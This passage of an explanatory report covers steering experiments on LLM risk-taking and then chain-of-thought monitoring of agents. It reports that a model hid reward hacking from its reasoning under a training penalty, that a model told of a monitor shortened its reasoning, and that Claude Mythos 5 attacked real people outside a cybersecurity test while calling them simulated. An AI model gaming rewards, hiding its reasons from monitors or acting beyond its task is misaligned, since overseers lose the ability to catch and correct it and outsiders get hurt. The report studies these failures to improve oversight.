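The fearful text may also have helped cause the refusal. The study reports that, on many tasks, steering was "largely cosmetic" unless the model reasoned first, which suggests that the emotion affected the choice partly through the reasoning. However, models that answered immediately often responded weakly to expected value too, so they may just be harder to influence. A better test would be to give the fearful reasoning to an unsteered copy of the model and see whether it also turns down the gamble.

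### The same push on words and behaviour

Researchers need to apply the same push to a model's self-description and its behaviour to find out whether both depend on the same internal representation. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3). They pushed each model at the same layers and with equivalent strength while it answered a questionnaire and while it made a risky decision. The questionnaire and the decision were in separate conversations, so neither answer could influence the other.

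They built directions in nine ways. Each direction is the difference between activations for a risk-seeking case and a cautious one.

| Source | Method | What the method compares |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Command | An order to take maximum risks, and one to be extremely cautious |
| Task instructions | Intention | A stated plan to seek gains in the game, and one to avoid losses |
| Model's own choices | Contrast | Situations in which the model takes more risk, and ones in which it takes less |
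| Model's own choices | Probe | The same comparison with different situations and a trained classifier |
| Risk descriptions | Risk domains | Someone who gambles, speculates and skydives, and someone who avoids such things |
| Risk descriptions | Thrill-seeking | Someone who craves excitement, and someone who prefers calm |
| Risk descriptions | Persona | The model's replies when playing a bold character, and when playing a cautious one |
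| Personality descriptions | Profile | Someone with the broad traits linked to risk-taking, and someone with the opposite traits |
| Personality descriptions | Composed | The same traits, with a separate direction for each one added together |

The personality descriptions use the "Big Five" traits that psychologists often measure (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and never mention risk. An earlier study of people linked risk-taking to high scores on openness and extraversion and low scores on the other three.

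One of the two decisions was the Columbia Card Task, a game with 32 face-down cards. Each gain card adds points, while a loss card subtracts a large penalty and ends the round. The prompt includes the number of loss cards and the value of each kind of card, and the model gives in advance the number of cards it would turn over. The other decision was the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which the model gives the number of times it would pump up a balloon. Every pump earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point, which wipes out the winnings.

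Kocielnik and colleagues read the probability of every possible answer instead of having the model write one. If *k* is the number of cards, the model's score is

log P(k > 16) − log P(k ≤ 16).

A model scores 0 if it is as likely to turn over more than half the cards as it is to turn over half or fewer. It scores about 1 if the probability of turning over more than half is 73%.

The self-reports came from two questionnaires designed for people. On DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they would be to do 30 risky things, including gambling and investing. The Big Five Inventory contains 44 statements about personality, none of which mention risk.

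As a control, the researchers applied eight random directions to each model. For each direction, they measured the difference in score between pushing forwards and pushing backwards. They counted an effect only if it changed the score in the intended way and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions. For example, if the random directions had an average effect of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, an effect would have to be larger than 0.35 to count.

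### What moved and what stayed still

The table counts combinations of method, model and test. For task instructions, the questionnaire figure also separately counts the versions written for the two games. Median effects are in standard deviations of the random pushes.

| Source of the direction | Decisions changed | Median effect on decisions | Self-reports changed | Median effect on self-reports |
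|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and personality descriptions | 0 of 40 | 0.7 (risk), 0.4 (personality) | 31 of 40 | 6.6 (risk), 8.9 (personality) |
| Model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | Weak and inconsistent | 1.8 |
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 33.4 (DOSPERT), 6.9 (Big Five Inventory) |

Pushing a model with a description of a risk-taker usually made it describe itself as more of a risk-taker, but never changed its decisions enough to pass the test. There may still be small effects on decisions, because the medians were slightly above zero. Pushes of up to eight times the main strength did not reliably change decisions either.

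Directions built from a model's own choices did the reverse. Their effect on decisions is less surprising, because the researchers built them from the same kind of decision. A direction built from one game had only 7% as much effect on the other game as on its own, so it can't represent a general willingness to take risks. A simple preference for large numbers would not explain the effect either, because the model answers with a number in both games and such a preference should have carried over.

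The effect of 42.1 standard deviations is measured against the effects of random pushes, not in cards. The push changed the answer far more than random pushes did, but those may have changed it very little.

Task instructions seemed to be the exception, since they affected both decisions and self-reports. But one of them told the model to "flip as many cards as possible", which could favour larger numbers regardless of risk. Kocielnik and colleagues identified 12 directions for such cues, including quantity, task wording and answer format, and removed them from the steering directions. Task instructions then kept only 32% of their effect on decisions (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%), compared with 74% for directions built from the model's own choices. What remained of the task instructions did not pass the test at any strength.

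The 32% may understate how much of the original effect concerned risk. In the card game, players take more risk by turning over more cards, so removing the idea of "more" also removes part of the idea of risk. The researchers acknowledge that some of these cues may be part of the strategy they intended to induce.

The directions that changed decisions had little in common with those that changed self-reports. Removing everything a direction shared with the other group left 92% to 102% of its effect. By combining directions from the two groups, the researchers could shift a model's self-report and its decisions the same way or opposite ways. Attempts to shift them opposite ways succeeded in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. In every model, the researchers could make the self-description more cautious and the decisions riskier, and they could produce the reverse about as often.

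A model's self-reports and choices can agree without coming from the same internal disposition, because two separate influences may happen to push them in the same direction.

### How far the split extends

People show a similar gap. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large 2017 study by Renato Frey and colleagues, in which people's answers to different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but their behaviour in risk games correlated only weakly with those answers or with their behaviour in other games. Some of the gap in models may therefore arise because the tests measure different things, even in people.

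The other steering studies partly support the split. A direction built from Gemma's choices changed its gambles, while one built from words about danger and safety hardly affected them. However, the feature for caution changed an investment choice and a direction for fear changed Qwen's gambles, even though neither was built from the model's choices.

The form of the decision may explain this. In the investment choice, the prompt labelled one option high risk and the other low risk, so a feature related to caution had obvious words to act on. Qwen reasoned in writing before it chose, so a fearful tone could affect the argument and then the answer. In the card and balloon games, the models answered with a number and wrote no reasoning. Descriptions of a cautious person might have more effect on choices in those games if the models could first write what such a person would do, but the study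 did not test this.

The 0 of 40 result does not necessarily apply to a chain of thought, mainly because the questionnaires asked for general self-reports, whereas a chain of thought gives reasons for one decision, such as "I'll turn over four cards because there are three loss cards". A push could alter the stated reason without changing any questionnaire answer, or change the decision without altering the reason or the answers. The study measured only the questionnaire answers and the decisions.

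Another limit is that the models were much smaller than today's leading ones, whose developers don't usually let outside researchers change their activations. Each decision was a single answer, so the study can't show what would happen over a long series of bets like those in the slot-machine experiment. The researchers created the conflicts between words and behaviour by changing the activations, so the 69% to 89% figure does not estimate how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

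### Why questionnaires can still predict advice

Fish, Sosa and Murthy found that models with bolder questionnaire answers also gave riskier advice. Their finding and these results can both be true because Fish and colleagues compared models that developers had trained differently, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues changed one thing inside each model and left its training as it was.

A developer's training may make a model cautious in both its questionnaire answers and its advice. If so, questionnaire answers would predict advice across models, but changing one model's answers would not necessarily change its advice.

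Training can also connect self-descriptions with choices. Kocielnik and colleagues cite an earlier study by Jan Betley and colleagues in which models trained further on risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking. A push along one internal direction may not have this effect because it changes only part of what training would.

Advice is also something a model says. When a model recommends paying for a course in a new career, it describes what someone else should do and risks nothing itself. Giving advice may therefore have more in common with answering a questionnaire than with deciding how many cards to turn over. This explanation fits Fish and colleagues' other main result, that the models' lottery choices did not predict how risky their advice was.

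If the explanation is right, directions built from descriptions of a risk-taker should make a model's advice riskier, while directions built from the model's bets should have little effect on its advice. Nobody appears to have tested this. Until someone does, a questionnaire is better evidence of which of two models will give bolder career advice than of which will choose the lottery over the $27.

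## What agents' written reasoning tells a monitor

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often using software or spending money without a person approving each move. Developers can have a second model, the monitor, read the agent's chain of thought and flag anything that suggests misconduct. Unlike an experimenter, a monitor usually sees each decision once and can't change the text or the activations to find out what caused the decision.

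Suppose a company gives an agent some surplus stock to sell. A buyer offers $27,000 immediately. If the agent waits, it has a 90% chance of getting $25,000 and a 10% chance of getting $92,000. The agent waits, and writes that waiting pays $31,700 on average. That is true, but the agent may have waited to win back an earlier loss, or because waiting came first in its list of options. Reading the agent's reasoning helps a monitor only if the agent would have written something different in those cases.

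Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can detect something about an agent's behaviour from its reasoning. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. An agent that writes "if I wait, I can cover last week's loss before anyone notices" has told the monitor enough to step in, even if the agent leaves out everything else that influenced it.

### When the text has to carry information

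Tomek Korbak and colleagues made the case for monitoring written reasoning in a 2025 position paper. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and a monitor can read them too. Models also tend to think out loud when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity fragile because new training methods or model designs could remove either the need or the tendency to reason in writing. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) cites evidence that monitors have learned a great deal from reasoning in practice, but also that models leave out information that influenced their answers, even when nothing in their training rewarded them for hiding it.

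A Google DeepMind study found that chains of thought are more faithful when the model can't do the task without them, according to METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models.

The stock sale is a poor case for a monitor by this standard, because a leading model can work out the $31,700 without writing anything. Selling forty lots over six weeks, with each sale affecting the next price, would probably force the agent to write down odds and running totals. Even then, it could leave out why it accepts a 90% chance of getting less than the firm offer. When an agent has to write out its steps, a monitor can see its calculations more reliably than its preferences, and risky choices depend on both. This follows from the argument, but nobody seems to have tested it on gambles.

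### Measuring monitorability

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of monitorability tests in 2025. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), which applied them to a Google model, describes three kinds of test. The last column gives a hypothetical version of each for the stock sale.

| Kind of test | What the experimenter does | Stock sale |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Changes the agent's input, checks whether its behaviour changes, and asks whether the monitor can infer why | Mentions a recent loss, and asks the monitor whether the loss made the agent wait |
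| Process | Sets a problem with a limited number of routes to a solution, and looks for the route in the reasoning | Sets a sale that the agent can price in only two ways, and asks which one it used |
| Outcome-property | Sets a question whose answer has a known property, and looks for evidence that the property affected the decision | Makes waiting a breach of company rules, and asks whether the agent took that into account |

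The intervention test is the most useful for studying rationalisation, because the experimenter knows one cause of the choice. It works only for influences strong enough to change behaviour. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) excludes cases where the intervention made a meaningful difference less than 5% of the time.

That study scores monitorability as

sensitivity × specificity,

where sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags and specificity is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

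A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms. If ten in 10,000 decisions involve misconduct, a monitor with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity scores 0.79. It catches eight of the ten but also flags about 100 decisions that involve no misconduct, so only about 7% of its warnings are correct. People would have to investigate each warning, and with risky choices they might find only another sensible-sounding argument.

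Monitorability can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra scored well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding that telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. This matters because longer reasoning generally gives monitors more to work with, as *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* notes from the OpenAI tests.

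OpenAI adds that most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests that instructed it to. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, so a model can become harder to monitor even as it breaks fewer restrictions. OpenAI thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that require less reasoning, but many gambles require very little, so the risk may still apply to them.

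Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Forkast reports that it scored 60.9% on this, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of this control, a model has to follow instructions within its chain of thought, such as numbering each sentence or avoiding a particular word. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model can hide more. Across twelve other models, Van Deventer and colleagues found that the ability to add or restyle text mostly went with higher monitorability, while the ability to leave things out sometimes went with lower monitorability. The ability to leave things out is more worrying for a monitor of risky choices, because an agent can hide a bad reason for waiting by omitting it and giving the average.

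### A penalty on the words

Training can unintentionally teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault.

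The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. They are easy to misread, because each is a percentage of something different:

- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. This is a fall in vocabulary, and says nothing directly about how often the model took shortcuts.
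- Features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is a share of the hacks, and not of all the model's answers.

To see what a monitor would have missed, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a period at the start of training, and that shortcuts increased at the same rate as the suspicious features.

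| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 | 26% more |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | 10% fewer |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | About four times as many |

A perfect reader of the text would have caught 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. That reader would have reported 10% fewer shortcuts, even though suspicious features rose by 26%. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have reported a much larger drop. Suspicious features are not confirmed hacks, so the true number of shortcuts might have risen less. But even if it had stayed at 1,000, the perfect reader would have counted 888 at the start and 636 at the end, and wrongly concluded that shortcuts had become less common.

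In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although it comes from a single comparison and a small run that did not produce any released model. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

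An investigator can inspect a finished program to find a shortcut that the agent didn't mention. A single stock sale doesn't reveal the agent's reason for waiting, because an agent that waits for a higher average return acts the same way as one that waits to win back a loss. If a developer penalised talk of winning back losses, the agent might stop mentioning it but keep trying to do it. Only the agent's choices across many sales would show its reason.

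### Stated beliefs that did not govern the action

A full account of an agent's reasons can also mislead a monitor. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43 for its model Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious one, the model attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated.

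In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the attack depended on the reason given in that statement. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the target and the limits of its task.

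The added information changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. With about four edits on average, it was more likely than not to say that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, yet it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They point out that such an instruction would normally come from the developer or the user, not from a summary.

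If the model had attacked because it thought the target was simulated, evidence that the target was real should have made attacks less common. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was engaging in motivated reasoning, meaning that its goal of completing the task shaped its conclusions. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the target was real. All 15 supported the view that it was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. If these were careless mistakes, some should have pointed the other way. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

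Alternatively, the model may have kept acting on a mistaken belief that it would have corrected if asked. A direct question prompts a model to weigh the evidence about a target, which it may never do in the middle of a task. The replay shows that the model's answers were a poor guide to its actions, but it doesn't settle whether the belief came first or the model constructed it to permit the attack. The lists of invalid arguments don't settle this either, because they come mainly from answers to questions rather than from reasoning during attacks.

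Either way, the result is a problem for a monitor that relies on a model's answers to questions. Steering had already moved small models' self-descriptions and choices in opposite directions, but here a much stronger model's words no longer matched its actions when researchers changed only the text it read. An agent selling stock might likewise turn down $27,000 after agreeing, when asked, that doing so would be reckless.

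A monitor looking for explicit reasoning about real harm during the attack would have found it in only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. Models that did consider harm often added that the target was simulated, and a monitor that accepted this would have let them continue. Anthropic describes a separate but similar incident in which Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged that run, because the reasoning appeared to justify what the model did.

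Other models also showed the gap between answers and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked after the kinds of edits that led them to call an attack harmful when asked. Only three showed a clear gap when asked whether the target was real, so the size of the gap depends on the wording of the question. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their behaviour, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. All the tasks came from cybersecurity and gave no odds or payoffs. The results are a reason to be cautious about agents' stated beliefs when they gamble, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents misreport their attitude to risk.

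### Reasoning written backwards from answers

Some models are trained on reasoning that was written after the answer was known. Developers often have many questions with good answers but no record of the steps in between, so they give a model both the question and the answer and have it write reasoning that connects them. They then train a second model on this reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how seeing the answer first affects the reasoning in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*.

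Peng and colleagues argue that students trained on reasoning by a writer who already knows the answer pick up a confident, direct style with little exploration. They argue that this style fails on unfamiliar problems, where the students don't know the answer.

They measure the answer's influence on the text in three ways. The simplest counts the words that the reasoning shares with the answer and that were not already in the question. Another asks how much easier the answer is to predict once one has read the reasoning, though sound reasoning should also make it easier. The third is the most relevant to rationalisation. It compares how uncertain a model is about each next word with and without sight of the answer:

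average of [H(next word | question, text so far) − H(next word | question, answer, text so far)],

where H is entropy, the same measure of spread that Wan and colleagues used for a model's prior beliefs, but here without the scaling. Suppose the text so far is "What matters most here is the", and the next word is equally likely to be "average" or "guarantee". The entropy is 1 bit. If a model that knows the answer is "wait" gives "average" a 90% chance, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. Knowing the answer has removed 0.53 bits of uncertainty at that word, which means that it is helping to choose the reason.

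Peng and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the model writing the reasoning, Qwen3-4B, not to reveal the answer until the end. On questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, the instruction reduced the number of words shared with the answer but increased the answer's influence on the choice of each word. They suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. As with Google's penalty, pressure on the wording hid the problem without fixing it. Having the model first outline abstract steps such as "plan" and "infer" reduced all three measures. Models trained on the resulting reasoning scored up to 10 points higher than those trained on reasoning that hid the answer.

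The study is strong evidence that a known answer shapes the text, and that training on such text can make a student model perform worse. It is weaker evidence that the student learns to rationalise. That would mean settling on an answer before reasoning, and the researchers measured the text and the scores, not the student's activations. Using a probe like Cox and colleagues' before and after training could test this.

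Post hoc rationalisation seems especially likely with gambles because they have no agreed right answer. A developer who wanted a cautious agent might supply the cautious choice in every training example and have a model write the reasons. If another developer supplied a mix of safe and risky choices, the model would stress the worst outcome when the choice was safe and the average outcome when it was risky. An agent trained on that mix could learn to pick reasons to fit its choice. Each example would read well on its own, so a monitor that read only one would have no reason to object.

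### Checks for an agent that takes risks

A company that lets an agent take financial or operational risks can test it without trusting its explanations. Most of these tests need a copy of the agent in a simulated environment, because a real decision, such as a stock sale, can't be rerun.

A tester can extend the mirrored-question test from wording to circumstances by giving the agent the same gamble in different settings, with matching odds and stakes, and comparing its choices. For example, the stock sale could become a choice between a repair that saves 27 hours of downtime for certain and one that saves 25 hours with 90% probability and 92 hours with 10%. The tester could also present the sale once after a month of losses and once after a month of gains. If the agent waits only after losses but cites the higher average both times, the average can't explain the difference.

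Changing the stakes needs more care. Under the power formula for value, multiplying every payoff by *k* multiplies the value of both options by *k*^σ, so the agent should still prefer the same option. A switch when the offer rises from $27,000 to $270,000 would suggest that something outside the formula affected the choice, but it could be a good reason, such as needing the money to pay staff. Matching also can't detect a bias that is the same everywhere, so an agent that is too bold in every setting will look consistent.

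Resampling, or running the same decision many times, shows how settled the decision is. If an agent waits in 11 of 20 runs but sounds certain in all 20, its tone doesn't indicate how settled the decision is. Resampling also reveals rare behaviour. In the institute's replay, Mythos 5 attacked in 12% of the runs that contained an explicit instruction not to. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 53% chance of seeing no attack. Resampling can't reveal a stable cause that the agent never mentions. For example, an agent that always takes the first option on the list will make the same choice in every run.

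**A tester can check whether the action depends on the text** by deleting, swapping or correcting parts of the agent's reasoning or notes, as in the perturbation tests on quiz questions and predictions of gambles. When the institute edited the summary in this way, the model's answers depended on the new information but its actions did not. Such tests can catch reasoning that an agent writes but doesn't use, but not a slanted argument that the agent then follows. They can also cast doubt on an honest agent that had worked out the average before writing it down. A company that rents a model through the internet may not be able to edit the model's reasoning.

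The company can judge an agent by its actions, recording the odds, the possible loss and the amount at stake in every decision. Software can also refuse any bet above a limit, before the money is lost. Both measures catch risks that the agent doesn't mention in its reasoning. Results alone are a much worse guide, because an agent that takes a 2% chance of a ruinous loss every week has a 35% chance of getting through a year without one, and would then look like a skilful trader. It is hard to infer motive even from a complete record, since a bet within the limit may be good judgement or the start of an attempt to recover losses.

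Limits and records take few resources and can cover every decision. Resampling and matched gambles multiply the number of runs, so they suit testing before release or a closer look at decisions that a monitor has flagged. An agent that recognises a test may behave better in it, so evaluators also need to compare its choices in tests with its record in use.

### The reply from those who defend monitoring

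People who favour monitoring claim that reading an agent's reasoning catches misconduct that would otherwise go unnoticed, even if the reasoning is incomplete. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, tested this by having GPT-4o monitor the reasoning model o3-mini for reward hacking in programming tasks. It found that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than looking only at the model's actions and outputs. GPT-4o was the weaker of the two models, which matters if people are to oversee agents more capable than themselves.

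A rough calculation from Google's figures suggests that monitoring can catch most shortcuts even when the model doesn't mention them all. At the end of the damaging run, the model still mentioned 64% of its shortcuts. If someone reading its reasoning caught all of those, and checks on its actions caught half of the rest, together they would catch 82%. Repeated misbehaviour also gives the reader more chances to catch the agent. If each shortcut had an independent 36% chance of going unmentioned, the reader would miss three in a row only about 5% of the time.

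The argument depends heavily on that independence. Independence is most plausible for misconduct that takes planning, because the agent has to write down many steps and may reveal its intent in any of them. It fails when the agent never mentions what influenced it. If a model always prefers the first option and always cites the average as its reason, a monitor that misses this once will miss it every time. The argument is therefore stronger for an agent that schemes to hide its losses over several weeks than for one that takes a single bad gamble.

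How much a monitor can learn from agents' written reasoning also depends on whether developers train against the monitor. The OpenAI researchers found that adding the monitor to the training reward could produce more capable and better-behaved agents when the optimisation pressure was light. But as Van Deventer and colleagues note, that study is also part of the evidence that training choices can lead models to obscure what they are doing. A developer who wants the reasoning to remain reliable has to forgo some of the short-term benefit of training on it.

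The institute's investigation raises doubts about Mythos 5's reasoning, but it also provides one of the better arguments for reading what models write about their choices. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios that offered a chance to attack outsiders. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never reached the final stage of an attack. When they held back, Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Those may not be the true reasons, and Opus 5.5 may have suspected a test. Still, they suggest that GPT-5.5 might go further if the obstacles disappeared. Someone who looked only at whether the attacks succeeded would have rated the two models as equally safe.
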